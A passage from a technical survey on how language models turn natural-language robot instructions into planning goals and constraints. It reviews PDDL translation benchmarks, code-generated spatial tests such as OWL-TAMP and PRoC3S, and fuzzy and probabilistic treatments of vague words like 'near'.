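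Balyo and colleagues tested six models from 2025 on 90 requests. Employees of their company wrote the requests, and more than half came from people who had never used PDDL or seen the domain descriptions. Four of the eight domains were standard planning problems, and the other four were modeled on video games. Half of the requests had no correct translation, and the model was supposed to refuse those and explain why.

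| Model | Correct responses | Goals written for the 45 inexpressible requests | Refusals of the 45 expressible requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 |

The best and worst models differ by only three or four requests, so the ranking means little. The scores also can't be compared directly with those from 2023, because the instructions were different. Many of the expressible requests in the standard domains, such as "Park car_05 at curb_5", nearly spell out the goal.

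### Requests that the vocabulary cannot express

In the shooting game, the domain describes weapons, ammunition and health. "Eliminate bot b1" can be translated, but "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun" cannot, because the vocabulary can't record which weapon did the damage. A model that translates it anyway might write a goal that is satisfied when any bot is dead. The planner could then use a pistol, and the tester would believe that the shotgun works.

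GPT-3.5 made this kind of mistake in examples given by Xie and colleagues, who did not measure how often it occurs. When they asked for two oranges on the table in a kitchen without oranges, its output included two made-up oranges. A program that checks names against the object list can catch this. The error is harder to catch when the instruction is "Put a sliced plate on the table". GPT-3.5 required the plate to be sliced, although its answer to a direct question was that a plate can't be sliced. When the researchers added an instruction to ask a question if a request was not achievable, the model flagged the missing oranges but still accepted the sliced plate.

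The six newer models wrote a goal for an inexpressible request in 18 of 270 attempts (6.7%). The prompt partly explains this low rate. An earlier version had produced many more such goals, so Balyo and colleagues added a list of reasons why a request might have no translation, including missing predicates, missing objects and ambiguity. One ambiguous test request was for an army of five "tanks" in a game with several kinds of tank. Any refusal counted as correct, even if the explanation was wrong.

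About four fifths of the six models' errors were wrong decisions about whether to translate an instruction at all. An unnecessary refusal annoys the user, who can rephrase the request, but an unwarranted goal goes to the planner, which may then produce a plan for a different task.

### Extracting constraints in stages

Instructions often restrict how the robot may reach the goal. "Don't break the vase" is one such restriction, and an instruction to visit every room with a bed, starting with the one that has the largest bed, restricts the order of the visits. *CaStL* (Guo, Kingston and Kavraki, 2024) uses GPT-4o to separate these restrictions from the goal before translating anything.

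1. The model replaces descriptions with names from the scene, so the instruction becomes "visit rooms 2, 5 and 6, and visit room 5 first".
2. A second query asks whether the instruction contains anything besides conditions on the final state.
3. If it does, a third query sorts the contents into goal conditions (visit the three rooms), orderings (enter no other bedroom before room 5) and things the robot must never do, of which this instruction has none.
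4. The model translates the goal conditions into PDDL. It rephrases the other constraints in fixed patterns, such as "do not do this until that is true", and writes a Python script that adds them to the planner.

Errors from the script go back to the model for repair, and another query checks whether the script matches the instruction. The planner treats an ordering like an extra precondition. For example, if the robot must visit all the other rooms before the backyard, the script blocks the move to the backyard until those rooms count as visited.

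PDDL has had its own notation for such constraints since version 3.0, but people rarely use it, so language models have had few examples to learn from and often get it wrong. Python also helps when one sentence stands for many constraints. "Do not touch the orange blocks" rules out picking up or unstacking any orange block, and a short loop can list all the combinations. In a test with many blocked actions, scripts succeeded in 36% of trials, while the model never succeeded when it had to write out every constraint separately.

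Guo and colleagues compared CaStL with a version that translates everything in one step and with an older approach that splits the task into a series of smaller goals. They used three domains (a house with locked rooms, a kitchen that makes sandwiches, and the blocks world), each in a simple and a complex setting. The table shows success rates averaged over the six settings. A plan counts as a success if its sequence of actions was right, even if the robot could not physically carry it out.

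| Instruction contains | CaStL | One step | Smaller goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conditions only | 96% | 71% | 49% |
| … and orderings | 94% | 84% | 45% |
| … and blocked actions | 87% | 61% | 20% |
| … and both | 78% | 62% | 20% |
| … and both, with objects identified by description | 75% | 41% | 23% |

Even when the instruction contained no extra constraints, the one-step version did much worse because it often invented some. Invented constraints lower coverage and can make an easy task impossible. Each setting had only 11 trials per type of instruction, so individual results are noisy, but the staged version had the highest average in every row.

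CaStL depends heavily on the examples in its prompt. In the simple kitchen, its success rate with blocked actions fell from 91% to 18% when the examples came from the blocks world. Some failures involved missing or nonexistent objects. In others, the model confused a condition with its negation, so the planner enforced the opposite of what the user had said.

### Goals that work but mean something else

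When the program rejected "washed" in the cup example, the model could have deleted the condition instead of correcting it. The new goal, (on cup1 top_shelf), parses and has a valid plan, so the program would return no further error. The planner would leave out the washing because a plan without it is shorter. Planners and validators check a plan only against the goal they receive, so they would not detect the missing condition.

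Feedback from a planner is still useful, because many drafts have no plan. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76.3% of the problems written by Llama 3.1-8B parsed, but a planner could solve only 9.7% of those. In a typical failure, the model described a truck, a package and a destination but left out the road between them. The failed search helps to locate the gap, but if the model adds a road that doesn't exist, the planner will accept it.

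A benchmark that detects wrong meanings needs a reference translation and a way to compare it with the model's. Comparing the text doesn't work, because one set of goal states can have many descriptions. In a world with only a red and a blue block, the goal "red is on blue" is equivalent to one that also states that blue is on the table and nothing is on red, because the first condition implies the other two. Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark by Zuo and colleagues, fills in the facts that a partial goal implies, then represents each problem as a graph of objects and statements and checks whether the two graphs match. The method needs special code for each domain, so it covers only a few.

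Rosa and colleagues used this check to measure how many wrong translations their own loop accepted. They ran the loop with GPT-4.1-mini on 60 Planetarium problems, with one worked example in the prompt. It accepted 35 translations, 12 of which did not match the reference. The critic was supposed to catch such errors but was unreliable. The researchers read 24 outputs from different benchmarks and agreed with its verdict on only 13. Three of the 12 outputs it had accepted were wrong, including one that left out an explicit request to minimize how often a rover recharges. Eight of the 12 it had rejected were faithful. It rejected one of these on the grounds that a crate could not be "clear" while resting on another crate, although "clear" only means that nothing is on top of it.

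Repair can make translations worse if the critic rejects good ones. On three other domains (depots, logistics and satellites), the share of problems that matched the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7% during repair.

Stronger models largely solved the Planetarium problems. GPT-5.5 matched the reference on 93% of them without an example and 98% with one, and Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on all of them. On problems with time or numeric quantities, the loop accepted at least 93% of these models' outputs, but at most 25% matched the reference. Many of those mismatches may be harmless. No equivalence check exists for these domains, so Rosa and colleagues used a stricter comparison that ignores only the objects' names and the order of the facts. On Planetarium, that comparison rejected almost a quarter of Opus 4.7's translations, even though they were all equivalent to the reference.

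These scores are weak evidence of performance on vague instructions. Much of the test data came from templates that turn PDDL into English, so the descriptions already list the relevant facts.

### Planning without a translation

Language models can also write plans directly, which avoids the risk of mistranslating the goal and doesn't limit users' requests to a fixed list of predicates. Translation is therefore worthwhile only if models translate more reliably than they plan, or if translation has some other advantage.

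Mantenoglou and colleagues used LexiCon, the benchmark with the locked green door, to measure how the success of direct planning changes as the number of constraints grows. They tested five models that reason at length before answering (GPT-5, o3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking) and four configurations that do not (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking). Each of the five environments had 150 problems with one to ten constraints. The models without extended reasoning typically failed on problems with more than one constraint. In the blocks world, o3 found a shortest valid plan for 76% of problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten.

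The models made different mistakes in their plans for the green-door problem. In o3's plan, the agent picks up a box it isn't facing. In Claude's, it drops the box in front of a door, where there is no space for it, and in R1's, it never takes the box to the required room. When the benchmark was built, a symbolic planner found an optimal plan for every problem, so the planning was manageable once the constraints were in formal notation.

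Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) also tested direct planning in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They described 50 tasks in ordinary language and checked every action against a PDDL model that the language models never saw. They tested four models from two families, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, with six prompting strategies and three agent designs, in 1,800 runs. When a model wrote the whole plan in advance, the best combination solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When agents acted step by step, and any action with an unmet precondition ended the run, the best result was 40%.

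Acting step by step should not be harder, since an agent can read the task with a few calls, work out the whole plan and carry it out within the call limit. Instead, the agents changed the world far more often than they inspected it, and most failed runs ended with an action that was impossible at that moment. Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the models recognized this in fewer than 10% of runs. A symbolic planner can prove that such a task is impossible by checking every possible state, if the problem is small enough.

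Neither of these studies asked the models to translate, and a model that overlooks a constraint while planning may also overlook it while writing PDDL. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*. They took 100 problems from the blocks world and 100 from CoinCollector, a game about finding a coin in a house, and paired each with a handwritten constraint of about one sentence, such as "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after." The table shows the percentage of correct plans in the blocks world, first without and then with the constraint. In the last column, the model wrote PDDL without the constraint, edited it to add the constraint, and had up to three attempts to resolve error messages.

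| Model | Direct planning | PDDL in one step | PDDL with editing and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 → 59 | 97 → 60 | 97 → 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 → 54 | 69 → 40 | 75 → 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92 → 48 | 65 → 39 | 66 → 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, non-thinking | 47 → 8 | 69 → 21 | 60 → 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 → 27 | 39 → 11 | 41 → 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 → 28 | 16 → 16 | 27 → 24 |
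| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 → 2 | 4 → 6 | 3 → 5 |

Adding a one-sentence constraint reduced the number of correct plans by a third or more for most models, with both translation and direct planning. On the constrained problems, translation with editing and repair did better than direct planning for five of the seven models, though several margins were small. In CoinCollector, which has only two kinds of action, direct planning did at least as well as translation for all seven.

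Direct planning also depended more on familiar words than writing PDDL did. When Huang and colleagues replaced the names in the blocks world with meaningless labels, DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking solved 33% of the unconstrained problems directly and 100% by writing PDDL. With constraints, it solved 12% directly and 30% by writing PDDL.

Unlike the model in the cup example, the models in this experiment also had to write the domain description, which made the task harder. Adding a constraint often meant changing the rules of the domain. For instance, to forbid stacking one particular block on another, the reference solution introduces a new predicate, "not-allowed", and adds a precondition to the stacking action. A designer who supplies a tested domain removes much of this work, so these results probably understate how well models can translate instructions into a fixed vocabulary.

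Jiang and colleagues supplied the domain and reported higher success rates for translation than for direct planning. They trained Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, to write PDDL problems for a planner and compared it with six larger models that planned directly: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude 3.5, Claude 4.6, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5. The small model and its planner succeeded on 78% of logistics problems, against 56.8% for the best direct planner, and on 87.3% of blocks-world problems with disguised names, against 82%. On a set of air-travel problems the two were nearly equal, at 99% and 98.9%. The comparison gave translation an advantage, because the small model had special training and a planner to do the searching. The researchers also counted a success whenever the planner solved the problem the model wrote, even if that problem differed from the one in the instruction.

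Translation also makes mistakes easier to catch before the robot moves, a benefit these scores don't measure. A person or another program can notice that a two-line goal is missing the word "clean". With a direct plan, they would have to check a long list of actions to find that none of them washes the cup.

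## Writing new constraints as program code

Suppose a planner has a predicate for "on" but none for "near". If a language model has to translate "put the banana near the apple" into this vocabulary, it can refuse, or it can write on(banana, table), which allows the banana anywhere on the table. A third option is for the model to write the missing test as a short program that takes a position and returns true or false:

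```
def near_apple(x, y):
    return abs(x - apple.x) <= 10 and abs(y - apple.y) <= 10
```

The planner proposes a position in centimeters, runs the function and keeps the position only if it returns true. The specified set is then a 20 cm square around the apple, minus the positions the planner's own rules exclude, such as those the robot can't reach. CaStL's scripts, by comparison, only combined predicates the designer had already defined.

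A program can express almost any condition, but the planner usually can't inspect the program's logic and can only test positions. A random position on a 60 cm square table passes this test about one time in nine. If every position it tries fails, the planner can't determine whether acceptable positions are rare or don't exist.

### Plans with open values

Curtis, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the PRoC3S*, build the constraints into the plan. Their system, PRoC3S, gives GPT-4 the instruction, a list of objects and their positions, the robot's skills and an example from another task. The model writes one function that returns a plan with some numbers left open and another that gives a range for each of those numbers. A sampler draws values from these ranges, and a physics simulator runs each resulting plan. The system accepts the first plan in which the arm can reach every position,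 nothing collides, the grasps hold and objects stay where the robot puts them.

One test task is to put a green block in a bowl when an orange block is sitting on top of it. In simplified notation, the model's first program is:

```
plan(dx, dy):
    pick  at green_block
    place at bowl_center + (dx, dy)

ranges:
    dx: -0.04 to 0.04
    dy: -0.04 to 0.04
```

The two skills take six coordinates, but the program leaves only two numbers unspecified. Blocks are 0.04 units wide, so the green block may land up to one block's width from the bowl's center in each direction.

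Every sample fails because the gripper hits the orange block. The system then sends the model the two most common violations and the steps at which they occurred. The model adds two actions at the start of the plan, which pick up the orange block and put it down at a point (u, v). The instruction doesn't specify where the orange block should go, and in the new program u and v can take any value on the table.

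The prompt requires every value in the ranges to achieve the goal and every correct answer to correspond to some values in those ranges. The system checks neither requirement. Its simulator tests only physical conditions, and the system treats any plan that passes these tests as doing what the user asked.

In the bowl example, either coverage or precision can fall short, depending on the bowl's size. If the block counts as "in the bowl" when its center is within 0.04 of the bowl's center, the correct offsets form a circle. The allowed offsets form a square that contains this circle but has corners outside it, so coverage is 1 but precision is π/4, or about 79%. If the bowl is larger and the limit is 0.06, the whole square fits inside the circle, so precision is 1 but coverage is only about 57%. The object descriptions in the prompt include the bowl's position but not its size, so the model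 had to write the constraint without that information.

Curtis and colleagues ran ten simulated tasks ten times each, with different starting positions, and judged the results themselves. They compared PRoC3S with two earlier methods. In LLM³, the model writes every number directly and receives feedback on failures. In Code as Policies, the model receives no feedback and writes a program that calculates one exact value for each number. The table shows average success rates and also lists the green-block task separately.

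| Method | Drawing shapes (4 tasks) | Blocks (4 tasks) | Household objects (2 tasks) | All ten | Green block in bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRoC3S | 82.5% | 67.5% | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| PRoC3S without feedback | 70% | 32.5% | 25% | 46% | 20% |
| LLM³ | 55% | 25% | 0% | 32% | 20% |
| Code as Policies | 22.5% | 20% | 25% | 22% | 20% |

The ranges helped because the model chose them to fit the instruction. With random noise added to its numbers, Code as Policies averaged 20%, no better than before. The noise prevented some collisions but also moved objects away from where the user wanted them.

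The benefit of feedback is harder to measure. The version without feedback had only one program, while the full system could request up to five more, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Results from only ten runs per task can also vary a lot by chance. PRoC3S drew a star successfully in 80% of runs with feedback and 100% without it, even though none of the star runs used the feedback. When a rewrite went wrong, the model rarely recovered in later rounds.

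On a real robot arm, PRoC3S succeeded in 14 of 20 runs across four tasks. Only one of the six failures occurred because it found no plan. The other five runs ended in failed grasps or collisions that the simulator had not predicted.

### Tests inside a planner

PRoC3S depends on the language model for the whole sequence of actions. *Open-World Task and Motion Planning via Vision-Language Model Generated Constraints* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduces OWL-TAMP, which leaves most of that work to a task and motion planner. This kind of planner searches for a sequence of actions together with the grasps, positions and arm movements that make it physically possible.

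In their main example, a robot has to put a banana near some other fruit, but a milk carton blocks every grasp on the banana. The system works in three steps:

1. The planner lists the actions that might be possible. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, picks a partial plan from the list and adds a description to each action. For the banana, one action is enough: place it near the apple and pear.
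2. For each description that restricts a position, the model writes a test function.
3. The planner looks for a complete plan that contains the chosen actions in the given order and passes all the tests. It may insert other actions anywhere.

The planner first tries to pick up the banana directly and finds no grasp that avoids a collision. It then backtracks and adds a step that moves the carton, so the model doesn't have to detect the obstruction.

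The system enforces the order of the actions in the partial plan by adding a marker for each one. Action i makes executed(i) true, action i + 1 has executed(i) as a precondition, and the goal includes the last marker. An ordinary planner can process these additions. The order matters for instructions such as "Weigh the shortest object and put it in the bin", because the robot could skip the scale and still satisfy a goal about the final state.

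Kumar and colleagues also supply a library of helper functions. One of them accepts positions within a threshold distance of an object along each axis, so the model doesn't have to invent a definition of "near", although choosing the threshold is a separate problem.

The researchers ran OWL-TAMP with GPT-4o ten times on each of ten simulated tasks and used handwritten programs to judge success. It succeeded in 92% of runs, including every run of seven tasks. The other three tasks were serving fruit and soup (9 of 10), putting cutlery in a mug with a ball stuck in it (7 of 10), and cooking a strawberry in a pan before moving it to a bowl (6 of 10). Code as Policies solved none of the tasks, and a version that could try 2,500 samples succeeded in 14% of runs. Direct translation into symbolic goals worked only on the three simplest tasks, which the existing predicates could express.

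The researchers also counted false positives, runs in which a system reports success but its plan violates the instruction. The table shows how many false positives occurred in ten runs of each of the seven tasks that needed new constraints.

| Task | OWL-TAMP | Without generated tests | Without partial plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook the strawberry, then put it in the bowl | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Put all the fruit to the left of a line | 0 | 9 | 0 |
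| Set up a cup for coffee | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Set a mug upright and put in whatever fits | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Put cutlery in a mug blocked by an orange | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Put cutlery in a mug with a ball inside | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Serve fruit and soup | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The two kinds of constraint prevent different errors. Without the tests, the planner put fruit on the wrong side of the line and reported success. Without the partial plan, it probably moved the strawberry to the bowl without cooking it, since a raw strawberry would still pass a test of its final position. OWL-TAMP's only false positive was in the soup task. Kumar and colleagues attribute that task's one failed run to a partial plan that could not be completed, which is hard to reconcile with a report of success.

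Two other ablations limited the search. With only one sample per action, the system usually chose good actions but couldn't find positions that satisfied the constraints. When it could try only one sequence of actions, it struggled on long tasks with obstacles.

OWL-TAMP was also slower with generated constraints, taking between 47 and 174 seconds per task on average, compared with 14 to 81 seconds when the researchers wrote the constraints by hand. Queries to the model accounted for about half of OWL-TAMP's time.

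The team then gave 19 instructions to a two-armed robot, including "Throw away anything not vegan in the purple bin", and it completed all of them. These results show that the robot can do a wide range of tasks, but they don't establish a success rate, because it also failed on some variants and similar tasks. Most of those failures came from the separate software for vision and arm control. The standard for success was also sometimes lenient. For "Clean the plate", the robot only had to put a sponge on the plate, even if the plate stayed dirty.

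### Constraints that cannot be met together

OWL-TAMP's most common failure was writing constraints that no placement could satisfy. In the strawberry task, the instruction calls for the strawberry to be in the pan first and then in the bowl, but the model wrote a test that required it to be in both at the same time. The prompt even included a similar example, in which a banana dries on a plate before going into a bowl, with an explanation that the final test should ignore the plate.

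A test that is impossible to pass makes the specified set empty, so coverage is 0 and precision is undefined because its denominator is 0. The robot does no harm but can't do the task. The same problem appeared on the real robot, where one generated constraint required two objects to collide.

The planner can't tell by sampling that a test is impossible to satisfy. In the task with the ball in the mug, the constraints were correct but the planner ran out of samples, which looked the same as failing on an impossible test. That task needed more samples, whereas an impossible test has to be replaced. OWL-TAMP's planner can backtrack over actions and positions, but the system has no way to correct a faulty constraint.

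Many such conflicts should be easy to detect before the search. Most of the helper functions define a box of allowed positions, so a program could check whether the boxes for the pan and the bowl overlap. If they don't, no position can satisfy both conditions, however many samples the planner takes.

### Acceptable placements that a test rejects

Success rates and false positives are poor measures of coverage. A run succeeds as soon as the planner finds one good placement, even if the test rejects almost all other good placements. A run that reports failure never counts as a false positive, so a test that rejected everything would have none. The version of Code as Policies with 2,500 samples had no false positives on six of the seven tasks, largely because it failed and reported the failure.

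One of OWL-TAMP's tests was far too strict. To check that a mug was upright, the model's test required all three of its rotation angles to be within 0.1 radians of zero. Two of these angles measure tilt, but the third measures which way the handle points, which doesn't affect whether the mug is upright. If the user doesn't care where the handle points, the test rejects about 97% of acceptable directions. OWL-TAMP still succeeded in all ten runs of this task, but the researchers had given the mug tasks a special sampler for orientations, which may have hidden the problem. In a cramped cupboard where the handle has to point sideways, the same test would make the task impossible.

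On this task, the planner needed an average of 696 samples with generated constraints and 365 with handwritten ones. This could mean the generated test was stricter, but the numbers varied so much between runs that the difference could also be chance.

The generated test's coverage would be straightforward to estimate directly. The handwritten programs that judged success could also check thousands of random placements, and the estimate would be the fraction of the placements they accept that the generated test accepts too. It would be only as reliable as the handwritten programs, but it would expose errors like the one about the handle.

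### Repairing faulty constraints

Some later systems can correct their constraints after a failure. Yan, Mengdibayev and colleagues (2025), in *Using VLM Reasoning to Constrain Task and Motion Planning*, describe VIZ-COAST, in which a vision-language model looks at an example scene and writes Python constraints that rule out actions the robot can't physically perform. The system responds to three kinds of failure:

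- If the planner finds no plan, the model has to loosen the constraints.
- If the code produces an error, the model receives the message and debugs it.
- If a plan exists but the arm can't carry out a step, the system temporarily blocks that step and tries again. After a set number of such failures, the model revises the constraints to account for them.

VIZ-COAST solved all 30 problems in a packing domain and all 30 in a cooking domain. In a third domain, where a robot rearranges blocks on a shelf, the constraints it wrote for the first problem prevented all motion failures across the 30 problems. Without feedback about its failures, it solved none of the cooking problems with more than two ingredients, even though it could try again in a new conversation after each failure. This is better evidence for feedback than the PRoC3S comparison, because the version without feedback also had extra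 attempts.

Feedback may help less when a model repairs a plan instead of a constraint. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) tested models on visual puzzles. With the same amount of text processing, fresh attempts solved 40.6% of the puzzles and attempts guided by images of the failure solved 39.1%, a difference well within chance. The guided models fixed the fault they were shown in 175 of 417 first revisions, but 132 of those plans then failed somewhere else. A corrected constraint leaves the rest of the plan to the planner, which may explain why it is more useful.

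In *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning*, Siburian, Shirai and colleagues (2025) use failures to add constraints. In one example, one robot arm holds a cucumber and the other can't fetch a knife without a collision. The motion planner reports the collision, and the vision-language model adds a statement to the PDDL problem that the second arm can't reach the knife. The task planner can then assign the arms differently. Across five cooking tasks, this correction raised the mean success rate by 32.9%.

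These repairs mostly concern what the robot can do, which a motion planner can check. If VIZ-COAST loosens a constraint too much, the motion planner still rejects impossible movements, so the mistake mainly wastes time. A constraint that expresses what the user meant has no such check. If no free position satisfies near_apple, the model can raise the limit from 10 to 30 cm, and no later step will detect that the banana is too far from the apple.

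*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes DRAGO, a partial safeguard for symbolic specifications. DRAGO uses fixed rules and a solver to look for faults, and a language model rewrites the specification only if they find one. DRAGO keeps the new version only if that version has fewer detected faults and doesn't improve the solver's result by loosening the requirements.

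DRAGO locates a conflict in a constraint program by removing groups of requirements and running the solver again. If the same method were applied to the strawberry, removing either "in the pan" or "in the bowl" would make the test satisfiable, so both belong to the conflict. The solver's results don't show which one to drop. Dropping "in the pan" is correct here because the partial plan already takes the strawberry to the pan first.

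For PDDL, DRAGO uses a different check, based on a simplified problem in which actions never make anything false. A strawberry that has been in both containers counts as being in both there, so this check alone would miss the conflict.

Across five benchmarks and four models, DRAGO broke 1.3% of the specifications that were correct at the start. When the models reviewed their own work, they broke 11.8% and repaired fewer specifications than they broke. DRAGO was 12.9 percentage points more accurate than the first drafts and 8.7 points more accurate than self-review. But it can't reliably detect a missing requirement, such as the deleted "clean" in the cup example.

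People can catch such omissions, but they can't review new code for every instruction. *Representation-Guided Generation and Integration of Executable Programs for Robot Manipulation* (Yang, Yu and Fan, 2026) reduces the amount of code to review by having a model write it once for each type of task. One function works out relations between objects, such as which cube supports another, and the robot reuses it for new arrangements. The system succeeded in 83% of real-robot trials on cube stacking, tangram puzzles and three-dimensional assembly. Its goals are images of the desired arrangement, so these trials don't test whether it can interpret a word like "near". But a designer could likewise review a reusable test for "near" before any robot depends on it.

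## When acceptability comes in degrees

For a robot to use a reusable test for "near", someone has to choose a limit, such as 10 cm, and any choice looks arbitrary. If a banana 10 cm from an apple is near it, so is a banana 10.1 cm away, since nobody would call one near and the other not. The same reasoning extends the limit to 10.2 cm and, after a few thousand steps, to the far end of the kitchen. This is a version of the sorites paradox, which the ancient Greeks stated for grains and heaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes the feature of vague words that leads to the paradox, known as tolerance. If a vague word applies to one thing, it seems to apply equally to anything only slightly different.

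Any sharp limit violates tolerance somewhere. Timothy Williamson and other "epistemicists" hold that words like "near" have sharp limits anyway. On their view, the limits depend on how people use the words, but nobody can fully know how. Most theorists of vagueness think the meaning leaves the limit open. Either way, the designer can't look up the limit, and the planner still needs a rule for the borderline cells.

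### What holds under every limit

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true under every admissible way of making it completely precise, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. This approach is called supervaluation.

Suppose the admissible limits for "near" on the 11 by 11 grid are 1, 2 and 3 steps. The eight cells next to the apple are near it under all three limits, and cells four or more steps away are near it under none. If the banana is two or three steps away, "the banana is near the apple" is neither true nor false. Requiring the sentence to be true therefore gives the constraint "within 1", while requiring only that it not be false gives "within 3". If the user's limit is 2, the first constraint wrongly excludes cells two steps away, and the second wrongly admits cells three steps away. Supervaluation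 doesn't rank the 40 cells at these two distances, although most users would prefer two steps to three.

The theory also has the odd consequence that it is true that nearness ends at some exact step, but not true of any particular step that nearness ends there. This is because each admissible limit puts the end at an exact step, but different limits put it at different steps. The range of admissible limits also needs limits of its own, and it is no clearer why 3 is admissible and 4 is not. Fine later proposed a different approach, in which vagueness concerns a whole range of cases rather than a single one.

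### Degrees and uncertain limits

Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy sets, introduced in 1965, do rank the borderline cells. An object can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set allows only membership or non-membership. A designer could assign a nearness of 0.8 to a cell two steps from the apple and 0.3 to a cell three steps away. The theory doesn't specify how to obtain these numbers.

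They can come from probabilities. The linguist Daniel Lassiter and the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman treat the limit as an unknown that a listener infers from the speaker's choice of words. *Fixing free parameters* explains the idea with "expensive", which means roughly "above some threshold price", where listeners use what they already know to work out the threshold. Linglib, a library of formal models from linguistics, gives the rule as

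P(s, θ | u) ∝ P_S(u | s, θ) · P(s) · P(θ).

Here s is the state of the world, θ is the limit, and u is what the speaker said. P_S is the chance that a speaker would say u in state s if the limit were θ. P(s) and P(θ) are the listener's beliefs about the state and the limit before hearing u.

Suppose someone reports that the banana is near the apple. The listener initially considers all 120 free cells equally likely, and does the same for the limits 1, 2 and 3. The speaker weighs how much the word "near" would narrow the listener's search against the effort of saying it. If the limit is 2, the word narrows the search to 24 cells. Let's assume that the odds of the speaker saying it are then 5 to 1, and that doubling the number of remaining cells divides these odds by 16.

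| Limit | Share of cells within the limit | Chance the speaker says "near" if it applies | Product | Probability of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.067 | 0.998 | 0.067 | 0.20 |
| 2 steps | 0.200 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.51 |
| 3 steps | 0.400 | 0.238 | 0.095 | 0.29 |

A limit of 1 would make "near" very informative, but the banana is rarely that close. With a limit of 3, the word would apply to 48 cells and give the listener little information, so most speakers wouldn't use it. The intermediate limit is the most probable, as it is in Lassiter and Goodman's model of "tall". Different assumptions about the speaker would change the figures.

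The limit, rounded to whole steps, is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A cell is acceptable if its distance from the apple is at most the limit. Cells one step away are acceptable to degree 1, cells two steps away to degree 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and cells three steps away to degree 0.3. A cut-off of 0.5 recovers the 24 cells of the original intended set.

The planner can also use the degrees without a cut-off. When the banana started in a corner, five steps from the apple, the constraint "within 3" made an optimal planner stop three steps away every time. Suppose instead that the planner scores each result by taking its degree of acceptability and subtracting 0.1 for each move. Stopping three steps away scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, stopping two steps away scores 0.5, and stopping next to the apple scores 0.6. If the penalty is 0.25 per move, the best choice is to stop two steps away.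 No penalty makes three steps away the best choice. If a carton blocks the eight cells nearest the apple, the planner can still choose a cell with a degree of 0.8 instead of reporting that the task is impossible.

Probabilities can also cover whole specifications, but for a single vague word it is enough to put them on the limit.

### Combining several degrees

Most instructions contain more than one condition, so the planner needs a way to combine their degrees. Richard Bellman and Zadeh gave a simple rule in *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment* (1970). They treated goals and constraints alike, as fuzzy sets over the same options. If option x meets the goal to degree G(x) and the constraint to degree C(x), its overall degree is

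D(x) = min(G(x), C(x)),

and the best decision is the option with the highest D(x). Suppose the user wants the banana near the apple but also wants room to pick the apple up. Cells one, two and three steps away leave enough room to degrees 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Combined with the degrees for "near", the minimums are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so the planner puts the banana two steps away.

Other rules for combining the degrees can lead to different decisions. Suppose option A meets two constraints to degrees 0.8 and 0.5, and option B meets both to degree 0.6. Taking the minimum of each option's degrees favors B, by 0.6 to 0.5, but multiplying them favors A, by 0.40 to 0.36.

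If the degrees are probabilities, the right rule for combining them depends on how the limits are related. Suppose the robot must put a banana and an orange near the apple, and it leaves the banana two steps away (probability 0.8) and the orange three (0.3). If one limit applies to both fruits, both placements are acceptable only when that limit is 3, so the probability is 0.3, the minimum of the two. If two people with independent limits each judge one fruit, the probability is the product, 0.24.

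Neither rule works for conditions that exclude each other. At two steps, the banana is near the apple to degree 0.8 and not near it to degree 0.2. The minimum gives "near and not near" a degree of 0.2 and the product gives it 0.16, but no limit makes both true, so the probability is 0. Fine used a similar case to argue against degrees of truth. A blob on the border between pink and red can also be borderline small. "The blob is pink and small" is then indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of sharpening the two color words makes both apply. A rule that uses only the degrees of the parts can't distinguish these sentences if the parts have the same degrees, but a planner that tracks the limits themselves can.

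The minimum and the product also behave differently on long lists of constraints. Ten constraints, each met to degree 0.9, have a minimum of 0.9 but a product of about 0.35. The minimum depends only on the least satisfied constraint, so if one constraint can't rise above 0.5, the planner gains nothing by raising another from 0.5 to 1.

### Are the numbers too exact?

Degrees avoid a sharp line between near and not near, but they require an exact number for every cell. The philosopher Susan Haack called this "artificial precision" in a passage that *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) quotes. She argued that fuzzy logic removes the need to decide whether a man of 5 ft 10 in is tall, but requires deciding that he is tall to degree 0.6 and not 0.5. Mark Sainsbury complained that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", since the theory replaces one artificial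 line with infinitely many.

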